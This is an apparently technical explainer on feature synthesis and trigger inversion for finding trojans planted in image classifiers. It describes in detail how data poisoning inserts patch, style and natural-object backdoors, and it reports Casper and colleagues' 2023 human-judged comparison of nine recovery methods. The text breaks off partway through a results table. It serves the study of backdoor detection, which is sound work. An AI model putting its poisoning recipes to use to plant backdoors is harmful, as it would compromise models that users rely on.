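# Can feature synthesis recover inserted triggers? Patch, style and natural-object triggers compared

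## Inserted triggers, feature synthesis and what counts as recovery

Feature synthesis is a way of studying a neural network by constructing images, or parts of images, that produce a chosen response in it. It requires access to the network but no photographs that already show the feature being studied. Researchers hope that such methods will expose faults that ordinary testing misses. To test this, they plant a fault by training an image classifier so that one feature produces a particular wrong answer, then check whether the synthesised images reveal that feature. Most of the experiments in which people judge these images date from 2023 and 2024.

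### How a trojan gets into a classifier

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns one number for each label on a fixed list. Usually, the numbers are probabilities and the label with the highest probability is the answer (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017, *BadNets*). A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, returns 1,000 probabilities for any image and always picks one label. Training adjusts the network's weights to make its outputs match the training labels as closely as possible. The developer then measures accuracy on a validation set, a batch of labelled images kept out of training.

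A trojan, or backdoor, is a fault that someone inserts into a model to link a specific input feature, the trigger, to a specific wrong output, the target class. Gu and his co-authors built a classifier for American street signs that labelled a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it had a special sticker on it. In their definition, the attacker wants a model whose accuracy on the user's validation images is at or above the level the user demands, but which gives any image with the trigger a label that the attacker chose and that differs from the one an honestly trained model would give.

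Data poisoning is the common way to satisfy both. The attacker picks a trigger and a target class, adds the trigger to some of the training images, relabels those images as the target class, and trains the network on the mixture. The network learns the real classes from the untouched images and learns to associate the trigger with the target class from the altered ones. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) altered between 10% and 20% of their training images in *Neural Cleanse*, but far fewer can be enough. Much of the human-judged evidence comes from an experiment in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, in which Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) poisoned one image in 3,000 for two of their three kinds of trojan. Their network contained twelve trojans at once and lost 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on clean images.

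### Patches, styles and everyday objects

A patch trigger is a small picture pasted into an image. One that Casper and colleagues used was a smiley emoji measuring 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the area of a 224 by 224 image. Their model classified 95.8% of validation images as "bullfrog" when the smiley was present. This percentage is the trigger success rate, the share of test images carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. During poisoning, the researchers varied the patch's colours, added noise, moved it around and blurred its edges, because the network might otherwise have learned to respond to any sharp-edged rectangle.

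A style trigger covers the whole image. Style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another, gave photographs of piggy banks the look of jellybeans, and the model labelled them "ruler" 96.0% of the time. Unlike the smiley, which is universal and works on any image, the jellybean style is class-universal and works only on piggy banks. For every poisoned piggy bank, the experimenters included an image from another class with the same jellybean style but kept its original label, so the network had to learn the combination of style and object.

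A natural-object trigger (the original paper says "natural feature") is an everyday object that already appears in the photograph, so the image doesn't need editing. The experimenters ran an existing object detector over the training photographs to find forks, and relabeled about one image in 1,500 as "cicada". This trojan was much weaker than the other two, with a trigger success rate of 30.8%, which matters when comparing how well a method recovers the three kinds. It may also be the most realistic. As Casper and colleagues point out, any network trained on ImageNet will come to associate forks with food classes, and learning to associate them with cicadas is much the same process.

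All of these triggers were made easy to see because the experiment tested whether people could recognise them. Security researchers work with a wider range. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts twenty attack methods by whether the trigger is visible, whether it covers a spot or the whole image, and whether it is the same in every image or made to fit each one.

### What test sets and saliency maps miss

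A trojaned model scores about as well as a clean one on a validation set if none of the images contains the trigger, such as a pasted-in smiley. Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier that output the target class for 99.9% of images with a small white square in the corner. Its accuracy on ordinary digits was 98.54%, compared with 98.88% for the clean version, which is too small a gap to justify rejecting the model.

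The fork trigger is different because ordinary test sets do contain forks. If forks appeared in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as often as relabelled images appeared in the training set, one in 1,500, about 33 validation images would contain one. At a success rate of 30.8%, the trojan would make the model misclassify roughly ten of these as cicadas. Those ten errors would hardly change the accuracy figure, and to find the trojan, someone would have to pick them out of thousands of other errors and notice the forks.

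Saliency methods, also known as attribution methods, mark the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. If a model labels a street scene containing a smiley "bullfrog", a good saliency map would highlight the smiley. But the investigator must already have that image, and anyone who has it can see the smiley and that the label is wrong. Casper and colleagues gave sixteen of these methods images that contained patch triggers and measured how well the highlighted pixels matched the patch's true position. Most struggled to beat a plain edge detector, which ignores the model altogether. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the output changes, consistently did better.

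Feature synthesis works backwards from a response, such as a high value for "bullfrog", to an image that produces it. In the basic version, the image begins as random noise. The network's derivatives show how a small change to each pixel would alter the "bullfrog" output, and the program repeatedly makes the changes that raise it until the output is high. Nobody supplies a smiley, but if training has tied "bullfrog" to smileys, something like a smiley might appear in the constructed image.

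The trigger might also not appear, for two reasons. First, the same output responds to actual bullfrogs, and nothing in the search favours the planted trigger over the legitimate class. Second, an image can raise an output without looking like anything. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report in *Feature Visualization* that plain optimisation produces noise and meaningless fine-grained patterns that the network responds to strongly. Useful methods therefore add a prior, which limits the images the method can produce or makes some more likely than others.

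### Why plant a fault

When feature synthesis on an ordinary model produces a strange image, it is hard to tell whether the image points to a real flaw or is an artefact of the method. With an inserted trojan, the experimenter knows the trigger, such as a fork, and can count how often a method leads people to identify it. Casper and colleagues chose this task because it resembles the practical problem of finding bugs that lie outside the available data, but has a known answer.

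Casper and his co-authors note that inserted trojans only partly resemble natural flaws. Inserted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so they may be much easier to find than flaws that arose by themselves. Success on inserted trojans is therefore only weak evidence that a method can find natural flaws. Failure may seem more informative, since a method that misses a strong association seems unlikely to catch a weak one. They don't draw that conclusion either, because twelve trojans and a multiple-choice survey are a narrow test. Such flaws do arise without an attacker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the American intelligence agency IARPA, describes "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns from its training data, such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds.

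### Two lines of work

Feature synthesis developed separately in interpretability and in security. The interpretability version, feature visualisation, optimises an image to activate a chosen neuron or output strongly, to show a person what that part of the network responds to. Olah and colleagues trace the idea to work by Erhan and others in 2009. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented it alongside a rival technique, which computed a saliency map for a given photograph instead of generating an artificial image representative of a class. The security version, trigger inversion, reconstructs a trigger by optimisation, usually to decide whether a model contains a trojan, and later methods followed the approach of *Neural Cleanse* (2019). Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, objected that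 existing inversion methods assumed a fixed pattern of pixels and so failed to detect style triggers. Reese and colleagues nonetheless call inversion "arguably the most successful approach" to detection in the competitive rounds of the IARPA programme, though one that needs a lot of computation.

### Fooling, detection and recognition

The two lines of work have different ideas of success, and claims that a method "recovered the trigger" can mean at least three things.

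The weakest standard for recovery is that the model returns the target class when the synthesised feature is pasted into new images. This is easy to measure, and high scores are unsurprising because many of the methods optimise for something close to it. A high score also doesn't show that the model contains a trojan. Gu and colleagues point out that models nobody has tampered with can also be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause an error, and that a single alteration can sometimes work across many images and several networks.

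Detection means deciding whether a model contains a trojan or which class is the target. Wang, Yao and colleagues list it as a separate goal from working out what the trigger is, and the decision need not depend on what the reconstructed trigger looks like. Their own method uses only the trigger's size, finding the smallest trigger that will push images into each class and flagging any class for which that trigger is abnormally small. It can also produce false positives, and on a face recogniser with 1,283 labels it flagged 23 innocent classes along with the true target.

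Recognition means that a person can look at a method's output and name the trigger, such as "fork". This is the standard that matters to someone trying to understand a fault, because knowing only that "cicada" is a suspect class would not tell a developer which photographs to collect or what to warn users about. Experimenters measure recognition by the recognition rate, the share of human judges who pick the true trigger from a list after seeing the output. Picking from a list is easier than naming the trigger unprompted, so the rate, if anything, overstates the method's success.

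*Neural Cleanse* gives a clear example of a reconstruction that fools the model but looks nothing like the trigger. Two of the models in the study were face recognisers that other researchers had already trojaned, one with a square in the bottom right corner and the other with a watermark made of text and a symbol. Each trigger covered 7% of the image. The method flagged both models and identified both target classes, though it also flagged one class that was not a target in the model with the square. Its reconstructed triggers succeeded more than 97.5% of the time, but they differed from the originals in position and appearance and were far smaller. By the study's measure, which roughly counts the pixels a trigger replaces, the square measured 3,481 and its reconstruction 311, while the watermark measured 3,598 and its reconstruction 574. Nobody surveyed people about these images, but a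 judge would have had little reason to identify the second reconstruction as a watermark.

Wang, Yao and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how those trojans were inserted. The attackers had designed each trigger to excite particular neurons, which had side effects on other neurons and left the model vulnerable to a range of patterns. The search returned the smallest pattern that worked. In the four models that the researchers had poisoned themselves with a plain white square, the reconstruction appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the square. So even with one method, how recognizable the trigger is in a pattern that fools the model depends on the trojan.

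According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), a paper on backdoors designed to evade inversion, security researchers long put much more effort into detecting the backdoored class than into reconstructing the trigger precisely, partly because a poor reconstruction was good enough to repair the model. Once the class is known, retraining the model to break the link between the trigger and that class brings the trigger success rate below 30%, even if random images stand in for the trigger. *Isolate Trigger* still argues for precise reconstruction, because newer attacks hide the trigger among ordinary features of the source images, and an imprecise method is liable to reconstruct those features and miss the trigger.

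## How each synthesis method searches for a trigger

In 2023 Casper and colleagues tried nine synthesis methods, seven from earlier work and two of their own, on their network with twelve trojans. They supplied the target class each time, so the search for the smiley trigger started from "bullfrog" rather than a thousand possible classes. For class-universal trojans, they also gave most methods photographs of the right source class, such as piggy banks. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model would usually have neither, so this test was easier than a real search.

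### The common objective

Nearly all of the methods solve a version of the same problem:

minimise over z: [average over x, t and l of L(f(A(g(z), x, t, l)), y)] + R(g(z))

Here z is the set of numbers that the search adjusts, and g turns them into a feature, such as a small picture. A places the feature in a photograph x at location l, after a transformation t such as a rotation. The model is f and the target class is y. L is the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives y. If y is "bullfrog", L is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.1 when it is 90%. R is a penalty on the feature. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used the averaged first term in *Adversarial Patch*, and Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) combined it with a penalty in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*.

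At each step, the program draws a batch of photographs, places the current feature in them, runs the model and adjusts z to lower the loss. The model's weights stay fixed.

Averaging over photographs and locations keeps the search from selecting a feature that works only by accident, for example because of something in one photograph's background. The transformations similarly discourage patterns that depend on the exact values of single pixels, because those patterns fail once the program blurs or rotates them.

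A method's prior can come from g, which determines which images the method can produce, or from R, which penalizes some of those images more than others. The nine methods differ mainly in their choice of g and R and in how they place the feature.

Different random starts give different pictures because the loss has many local minima. Casper and colleagues produced 100 pictures with each of the older methods and kept the ten with the best loss. The loss measures how well a picture drives the model towards the target class, plus any penalty. The ten pictures kept were not necessarily the most recognisable, because the researchers could not have selected for resemblance to the trigger without giving away the answer.

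### Masks and patterns: Neural Cleanse and TABOR

*Neural Cleanse* and its successor TABOR describe a trigger with a mask m and a pattern p. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel position, and the pattern holds a colour. They combine with a photograph x as follows:

x' = (1 − m)x + mp

The mask m sets how much of the pattern p replaces the photograph at each pixel, from none at 0 to all at 1. If m is 0.25, a pixel with brightness 200 in the photograph and 0 in the pattern comes out at 150. The search adjusts m and p together and uses the same pair for every photograph. It needs no separate location or transformation because the mask fixes the trigger's position and shape.

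Without a penalty, the search could reach an easy but useless solution by setting m to 1 everywhere and making p a picture of a bullfrog, which would replace every photograph with a bullfrog. *Neural Cleanse* therefore adds the sum of the mask's entries, multiplied by a weight, to the loss, so that the search favours triggers that change little of the photograph. It also uses this sum as the trigger size when comparing classes.

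Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) developed *TABOR* after examining the results of this kind of search on two traffic-sign classifiers, one clean and one with a trojan. The loss isn't convex, so the search always returns some pattern, even for a class with no trigger. Many of the wrong patterns were scattered specks or large smears, and others were compact but covered the traffic sign itself. Even when the search found the real trigger, it tended to return a larger shape that overlapped the trigger. TABOR adds a penalty for each of these faults.

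| Fault | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Too large | λ₁E(m) + λ₂E((1 − m)p) |
| Scattered | λ₃s(m) + λ₄s((1 − m)p) |
| Covers the main object | λ₅L(f((1 − m)x), correct class) |
| Includes irrelevant surroundings | λ₆L(f(mp), target class) |

E is the elastic net, which adds two standard measures of the size of a list of numbers (the L1 and L2 norms). The function s adds up the squared differences between each entry and its neighbours, so a solid block scores low and scattered dots score high. Both penalties apply to the mask and to the part of the pattern outside the mask, which should stay blank. The third penalty is calculated with the trigger's region blanked out, and rises if the model no longer gives the photograph its correct label, since the trigger was then probably hiding the object. The fourth is calculated on the trigger alone, with no photograph behind it, and rises if the model fails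 to return the target class. Guo and colleagues took this idea from saliency methods that look for the smallest set of pixels sufficient to produce an output.

The six penalty weights, λ₁ to λ₆, start small, so the early search mostly optimizes for fooling the model. The program multiplies the weights by a fixed factor whenever the trigger's misclassification rate reaches a threshold, and divides them by the same factor when it doesn't. This continues until the penalties stop changing. For detection, TABOR then ranks the reconstructed triggers by a score that combines their size, how scattered they are, and how the model behaves on images with the trigger, on images with the trigger cut out, and on the trigger alone.

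These penalties suit the triggers Guo and colleagues had in mind, which were geometric shapes or common symbols in the corner of an image. The team excluded triggers in the middle because those might cover the object and change how a person would label the picture. The patches in the 2023 experiment could land anywhere, and half of them were class-universal, which conflicts with the fourth penalty. For example, a green star made the model answer "orangutan" only on photographs of wallets. A perfect reconstruction of the star without a wallet should not produce "orangutan", so the fourth penalty would count against it.

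Casper and colleagues first reproduced TABOR's original results on small triggers and then tuned its settings for their ImageNet network. TABOR penalizes large masks, which rules out a trigger that covers the whole image, so for the style trojans they gave every pixel of the mask the same value and relaxed the penalties.

With a uniform mask, the formula lays the same translucent picture over every photograph. This overlay can have the colours and texture of jellybeans, but it can't reproduce style transfer exactly, because style transfer changes each photograph according to the shapes in it, while p is always the same. The adapted TABOR can therefore cover the same area as a style trigger but only approximate its effect.

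### Feature visualisation: the target output and ten inner neurons

In feature visualisation, the feature g(z) is the entire input image, with no photograph involved, and the search maximises the activation of one chosen neuron. The experiment included four versions, which combined two ways of representing the image with two choices of neuron. All four used Lucent, an existing software library.

The first representation is Fourier, in which an image is a sum of waves. Broad waves give large patches of light and dark, and fine ones give detail. The search adjusts the strength of each wave instead of the colour of each pixel. Any image can be represented this way, so the Fourier representation changes how the search proceeds without excluding any images. Adjusting one wave alters the whole image, and with suitable scaling the search is less likely to settle on the pixel-level noise that plain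 optimisation produces.

The second uses a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN (Casper and colleagues expand the C as "convolutional"), a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Running it at every position produces an image, and the search adjusts the network's weights. Neighbouring positions have nearly the same coordinates, so they tend to get nearly the same colour, which gives the images smooth curves and clean regions. Unlike the Fourier representation, a small CPPN limits what can appear, because noise and very fine texture are hard for it to produce.

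Each representation can target the output for a class, such as "bullfrog", or neurons inside the network. For each trojan, Casper and colleagues visualised ten neurons from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class outputs. To choose them, they passed validation images through the network, doubled the activation of one neuron at a time and picked the ten neurons for which this raised the target class's output most on average.

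In the type of network they used, a ResNet50, each class output is a weighted sum of the penultimate activations plus a constant. If neuron j has activation aⱼ and its weight for the target class is wⱼ, doubling the activation adds exactly wⱼaⱼ to the output. The procedure therefore ranks neurons by

wⱼ × (average of aⱼ over the validation images)

This ranking could easily miss a trigger. Suppose one neuron has a weight of 0.5 and an average activation of 0.4, so doubling it adds 0.2. Another has a weight of 1 and fires strongly at smileys but almost never otherwise, so its average activation is 0.01 on validation images that contain no smileys. Doubling it adds only 0.01, so it ranks far down the list, even though it is the neuron an investigator would most want to see. Casper and colleagues don't report whether their network contained neurons like this. It may have spread each trigger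 over many neurons, in which case no single neuron would show it clearly.

The inner versions also spread the same effort across several neurons. Each of the ten final pictures is made for a different neuron, so a trigger that only one neuron detects can appear in at most one picture. The optimiser sometimes failed, and when all ten runs for a neuron failed, the survey showed a grey square.

Working without photographs also makes it harder for feature visualisation to find class-universal trojans. These depend on a combination, here a piggy bank with a jellybean texture, and the search doesn't start from an image of a piggy bank. To raise the "ruler" output through the trojan, it would have to construct both the piggy bank and the texture, when drawing a ruler would be enough. The result may therefore show typical features of the target class and miss the trigger. Casper and colleagues ran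 into a similar problem in 2021 with an ordinary classifier, which classified a photograph of a bee as a fly when a traffic light was pasted into it. Patches that they had optimised on bee photographs contained coloured circles that suggested the traffic light, but visualisations of the "fly" output gave only limited evidence of such a feature.

### Adversarial patches

The adversarial patch method again uses photographs, with the common objective in its simplest form. Here z holds the pixels of a small picture, and g leaves them unchanged. At each step the program rotates or rescales the patch, pastes it at a random place in a random photograph and adjusts its pixels to make the target class more likely. In the original work, Brown and colleagues printed a patch aimed at "toaster" and put it on a table beside a banana. The model classified the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence before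 the patch was added and as "toaster" with 99% confidence afterward.

For the trojan experiment, Casper and colleagues started each patch from random pixels and added a total variation penalty, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. The penalty discourages speckle but does little else to make the patch look like an object. Averaging over random locations suits the planted patch triggers well, since the researchers inserted those at random locations too.

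The main difficulty is that the most effective patch may not look like anything in particular. In their toaster experiments, Brown and colleagues found that optimised patches fooled the models far more effectively than a picture of a real toaster. They suggest that a classifier which must give one label to a scene with several objects learns to pick out the most salient one, and that optimisation can make a patch more salient to the network than any real object. The same could happen in a search for the smiley, because other arrangements of pixels may work just as well.

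Brown and colleagues also kept a patch close to a tie-dye pattern during training and gave it the outline of a peace sign, and it still had much of its ability to fool the classifier. A person looking at this patch would report the tie-dye and peace sign that the researchers chose, not the pixel changes that fooled the classifier. The trojan experiment imposed no such disguise, but what people see can still differ from what the model responds to.

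### RFLA: searching inside an image generator

A robust feature-level adversary (RFLA) is also a patch that the program pastes into photographs, but an image generator draws it. Casper et al. (2021) used BigGAN, a network trained on ImageNet to turn random numbers into realistic pictures. Its early layers hold a rough description of the picture, called latents, which later layers turn into pixels. RFLA starts with an ordinary generated picture and adjusts the latents at one layer. A small change to the latents might add an eye or alter a coat of fur, whereas a small change to the pixels adds only faint noise.

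In the common objective, z is the change to the latents and g is the rest of the generator. This g is a strong prior because most of its output consists of shapes and textures that occur in photographs. The patches covered one sixteenth of the image. During training, the program varied their colour and perspective, rotated them, blurred them and added noise, which let the successful ones work even when printed and photographed.

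The penalty can also discourage patches that raise the target output simply by resembling the real class. In full, the 2021 penalty was

R = λ₁(total variation) + λ₂(loss for looking fake) + λ₃(entropy) − λ₄(loss for the target class)

The last three terms apply to the patch on its own. The second penalises a patch for looking fake, as scored by a network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones. The third penalises the entropy of a classifier's output, which is high when its probabilities spread over many classes, so it favours a patch that looks clearly like one thing. The final term uses the classifier too, and its minus sign means the penalty falls as the target label becomes less probable for the patch alone. A patch aimed at "bullfrog" would therefore gain nothing from looking like a frog, which favours other features that raise the "bullfrog" probability.

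The disguise was imperfect. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" looked like a crane but had some of a pufferfish's colouring and pattern, which the researchers suspected became more prominent when the patch shrank to fit into a photograph. A small patch needs more than a resemblance to the target class to work, though. When the researchers pasted in ordinary pictures of the target class at the same size, the model's average confidence in that class was only 0.0024. They also compared seven versions of the method on 250 disguised patches each. Patches optimised directly in pixels, without the generator or the disguise terms, fooled the network least, so the generator seems to help the method find effective patches as well as make them recognisable to people.

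The 2021 work included a "channel" form of the attack that could be relevant to style triggers. It changed a quarter of the generator's internal channels across the full height and width of the picture, which altered texture throughout the image. Casper and colleagues found it hard to make such changes work for any image and settled for changes that worked within one source class. These attacks altered images that the generator had made, so they would need further work before they could apply a texture to a given photograph. The 2023 comparison used only the patch form of the attack.

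### RFLA-Gen: retraining the generator

Each RFLA search produces one patch. Casper and colleagues introduced a variant, RFLA-Gen, that fine-tunes the generator, so z is the generator's weights. At each step, the generator turns new random numbers into patches, the program pastes them into photographs, and training adjusts the weights so that the generator's patches in general make the classifier predict the target class. The trained generator can then produce any number of different adversarial patches, each from new random numbers.

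Producing many patches this way and screening them for the best ones takes little compute. Fine-tuning also changes the prior. Ordinary RFLA leaves the generator intact, so its images stay near what BigGAN can already generate, whereas fine-tuning alters the generator and can move its output away from realistic images, especially if training runs for long. Casper and colleagues report that the two methods gave visibly different patches for the same trojans.

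The generator's training affects both versions. BigGAN learned from ImageNet photographs, which don't typically look like a smiley emoji or a flat green star. The researchers also chose natural-object triggers that are not ImageNet classes. Forks appear in ImageNet's pictures of food, so the generator has probably learned something about how they look, but it has no "fork" class to start a search from.

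### SNAFUE: from synthetic patches to real photographs

SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings) uses synthetic patches to guide its search for real images. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) introduced it in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, and the 2023 comparison counted it as one of its two new methods. Casper and colleagues preferred real images mainly because people often find synthetic features hard to describe, and because even a describable feature may fool the model through a hidden pattern rather than through what people see in it. A photograph of a cat is easier to name, and if pasting it into another picture changes the model's answer, the cause cannot be a pattern hidden by an optimiser.

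The method begins with RFLA patches. By default, it trains 30 for the chosen target class and keeps the ten most effective. It adjusts the generator's input as well as its latents, and uses a classifier to keep the patches from looking like the target class. It drops the two terms that make a patch look realistic because the final images will be real.

The method then uses a pool of candidate images, which need no labels. Casper and colleagues report a pool of 265,457 images. It included 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, 100,000 from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, 57,500 from OpenSurfaces, a catalogue of surfaces and materials, and 37,953 from the Broden collection. These add up to 245,453, about 20,000 fewer than the reported total. The 2022 paper also lists four trojan triggers among the candidates, too few to explain the gap.

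The program passes every candidate and all ten synthetic patches through the model under study and records each image's penultimate-layer activations as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Two images have similar embeddings if the model treats them similarly at that stage. The program needs to embed the candidates only once per model because it can reuse their embeddings for every target class.

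Before comparing the two sets, SNAFUE weights the embeddings of the synthetic patches in two ways. The first weighting concerns the entries of the embedding. If the ten patches work for a common reason, they should agree on the entries that matter. For each entry j, the program divides the standard deviation across the ten patches by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation cvⱼ, and sets the weight to

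wⱼ = 1 − cvⱼ, or 0 if cvⱼ is greater than 1

An entry with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75. An entry with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 gets a weight of zero, because its value varies too much across the patches.

The second weighting concerns whole patches, and is meant to give the more effective ones more influence. If δᵢ is the average rise in the target class's probability when the program inserts patch i, then

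hᵢ = (δᵢ − δ_min) / (δ_max − δ_min)

so the best of the ten patches gets a weight of 1 and the worst gets 0.

SNAFUE then computes the cosine similarity between each candidate and each weighted patch. This is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, and is 1 when they point in the same direction. The second weighting multiplies a patch's whole embedding by a single number, such as 0.3 or 0.9. This changes the embedding's length but not its direction, so the cosine stays the same. If the program follows the formulas as written, hᵢ therefore removes the weakest patch and leaves the other nine with equal influence. The first weighting can change the cosine because it multiplies different entries by different amounts, which changes the embedding's direction.

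The program takes the 300 candidates most similar to any of the synthetic patches, leaving out any image for which the model already ranks the target class among its top ten labels. It then pastes each candidate at random locations into 50 source photographs and keeps the ten that most raise the model's confidence in the target class. That takes 15,000 insertions if each candidate goes once into each photograph, compared with about 13.3 million for the whole pool. Training the synthetic patches takes most of the computing time.

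Excluding images that already look like the target class makes sense for an ordinary model, where a photograph of a bullfrog would raise the "bullfrog" score without revealing a flaw. With a trojaned model, the filter could discard the images the investigator needs. If the pool contained a picture with a smiley, the trojan might well make the model label it "bullfrog", and the filter would then exclude it. The same could happen to photographs of forks when the target is "cicada", although less often because the fork trojan is weaker. Class-universal triggers should be less likely to be filtered out, since they don't work without the source object.

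Casper and colleagues tested whether SNAFUE could find a true trigger by adding the four patch triggers to its candidate pool. The correct patch reached the final ten in two of the four cases. They don't say whether the similarity search, the filter or the final screening eliminated the other two. This was an easier test than usual, because SNAFUE can only return candidates from its pool, and in general the pool may not contain the trigger or anything like it.

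Casper and colleagues tested 100 random pairs of source and target classes in an ordinary network. Screening more candidates improved the final images, but training anywhere from 4 to 64 synthetic patches gave about the same result, which they attributed to redundancy among the patches. This redundancy reduces computation, since a few patches are enough, but it also means that repeated searches can keep finding one weakness and miss others. Even a coherent set of photographs can be ambiguous. One set returned for two similar dog breeds shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and nobody could tell by looking which of these affected the model.

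### Which triggers each method can express

A method can recover a trigger only if its g and its way of placing the feature can produce something close to it. The table gives each method's prior and the kinds of trigger it can express, based on its algorithm rather than test results. "Swatch" means the method can show a style's texture inside a pasted square but can't apply it to the whole photograph. For natural-object triggers, every patch method pastes in a picture of the object, whereas in the poisoned training images the object was already part of the scene.

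| Method | Prior | Patch | Style | Natural object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Small, compact region in a fixed place; for styles, a uniform mask and relaxed penalties | Yes | Roughly, as one overlay for all photographs | Yes, as one fixed picture |
| Fourier, target output | Any image, with the search steered away from pixel noise | Yes | Yes, as a texture filling the image | Yes |
| Fourier, inner neurons | As above, for ten neurons active on ordinary images | If a chosen neuron responds to it | If a chosen neuron responds to it | If a chosen neuron responds to it |
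| CPPN, target output | Smooth curves and clean regions | Yes, simplified | Coarse textures | Yes, simplified |
| CPPN, inner neurons | As above, for ten neurons active on ordinary images | If a chosen neuron responds to it | Coarse textures, if a chosen neuron responds | If a chosen neuron responds to it |
| Adversarial patch | Any small picture that survives transformation, with a penalty on speckle | Yes | Swatch | Yes |
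| RFLA | Pictures close to what the generator already draws | If the generator can approximate it | Swatch | If the generator can approximate it |
| RFLA-Gen | Pictures from a generator that training can move away from realistic images | Probably, after enough retraining | Swatch | Probably, after enough retraining |
| SNAFUE | Only the images in the candidate pool | If the pool has a similar picture | Swatch, if the pool has the texture | If the pool has the object |

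## The controlled experiment with human judges

A method that can express a trigger may still produce pictures in which people don't recognise it. In 2023 Casper and colleagues measured how often each of the nine methods succeeded by showing its pictures to paid survey-takers and asking them to pick out the trigger.

### The network and its twelve trojans

The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet50 for two passes through ImageNet's training set with poisoned images mixed in. They inserted four trojans of each kind. They drew each target class at random from the 1,000 labels, along with a source class if the trojan needed one, so the target gives no hint of the trigger. They chose visually distinct triggers that most people would recognize.

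Half of the patches and half of the styles were universal, and all four natural-object triggers were.

| Trigger | Kind | Works on | Target class | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
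| Jaguar | Style | Any image | Vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural object | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural object | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural object | Any image | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural object | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

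The patches and styles worked about equally well, with average success rates of 95% and 94%. The natural objects averaged only 37%, despite a poisoning rate twice as high. This is likely due in part to how the researchers picked the images to relabel. They set the object detector's threshold so that it flagged about one image in 1,500, and any image whose fork scored below the threshold kept its correct label. The network would therefore have been trained on some images of forks that were not labeled as cicadas.

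In an earlier draft, Casper and colleagues reported that the network lost less than two percentage points of clean accuracy and that all but one of the natural-object triggers worked on at least 40% of images. In the published version, the loss is 2.9 points and only the donut trigger works on at least 40% of images. The network also contained four more natural-object trojans, which the researchers kept secret and left out of the surveys. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later contest that used these four as a challenge.

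### The surveys

The researchers ran ten surveys, one for each of the nine methods and one that combined them all. Each went to 100 contractors, and nobody could take more than one, so what a person learned from one method's pictures could not affect their answers about another's. Each survey had one question per trojan and an attention check with an obvious answer. The researchers threw out the responses of anyone who failed the check.

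For each question, judges saw the ten pictures a method had produced for one trojan, or all 90 in the combined survey, and answered "Which of the 8 images below do they remind you of?" For natural objects, the eight options were words. A judge who picked at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

The judges had to say what the pictures resembled, not what makes the model go wrong, so they could answer correctly without knowing that the pictures were related to a classifier. This makes the task simple enough for people with no training, but the score then depends on which alternatives the researchers supplied. They aimed for moderately difficult ones with similar colours or meanings, but the difficulty varied. The alternatives to "donut" were muffin, cake, baguette, cupcake, Danish, pie and croissant. Those for "apple" included goat, clouds and shoes, so a judge who could make out only a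 round piece of fruit had few other options to consider, mainly berries. A low score for the donut and a high one for the apple could therefore reflect equally good pictures.

### Results by kind of trigger

The next table gives the recognition rate, in per cent, for every trojan in every survey. The row for each kind of trigger is the unweighted average of the four rows above it.

| Trigger | TABOR | Fourier, inner | Fourier, target | CPPN, inner | CPPN, target | Adv. patch | RFLA | RFLA-Gen | SNAFUE | All nine |
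|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | 12 | 3 | 12 | 31 | 97 | 26 | 62 | 71 | 34 | 70 |
| Clownfish | 15 | 24 | 19 | 64 | 75 | 54 | 93 | 10 | 67 | 73 |
| Green star | 4 | 6 | 11 | 19 | 73 | 63 | 37 | 16 | 4 | 55 |
| Strawberry | 47 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 49 | 10 | 69 | 9 | 35 |
| **Patches** | 20 | 11 | 12 | 29 | 62 | 48 | 51 | 42 | 29 | 58 |
| Jaguar | 28 | 30 | 35 | 14 | 21 | 22 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 12 |
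| Elephant skin | 32 | 14 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 43 | 8 | 4 |
| Jellybeans | 45 | 26 | 14 | 18 | 1 | 33 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Wood grain | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 26 | 3 | 21 | 7 |
| **Styles** | 27 | 18 | 13 | 10 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Fork | 1 | 6 | 10 | 39 | 83 | 90 | 98 | 1 | 71 | 88 |
| Apple | 8 | 6 | 4 | 47 | 69 | 1 | 61 | 96 | 97 | 94 |
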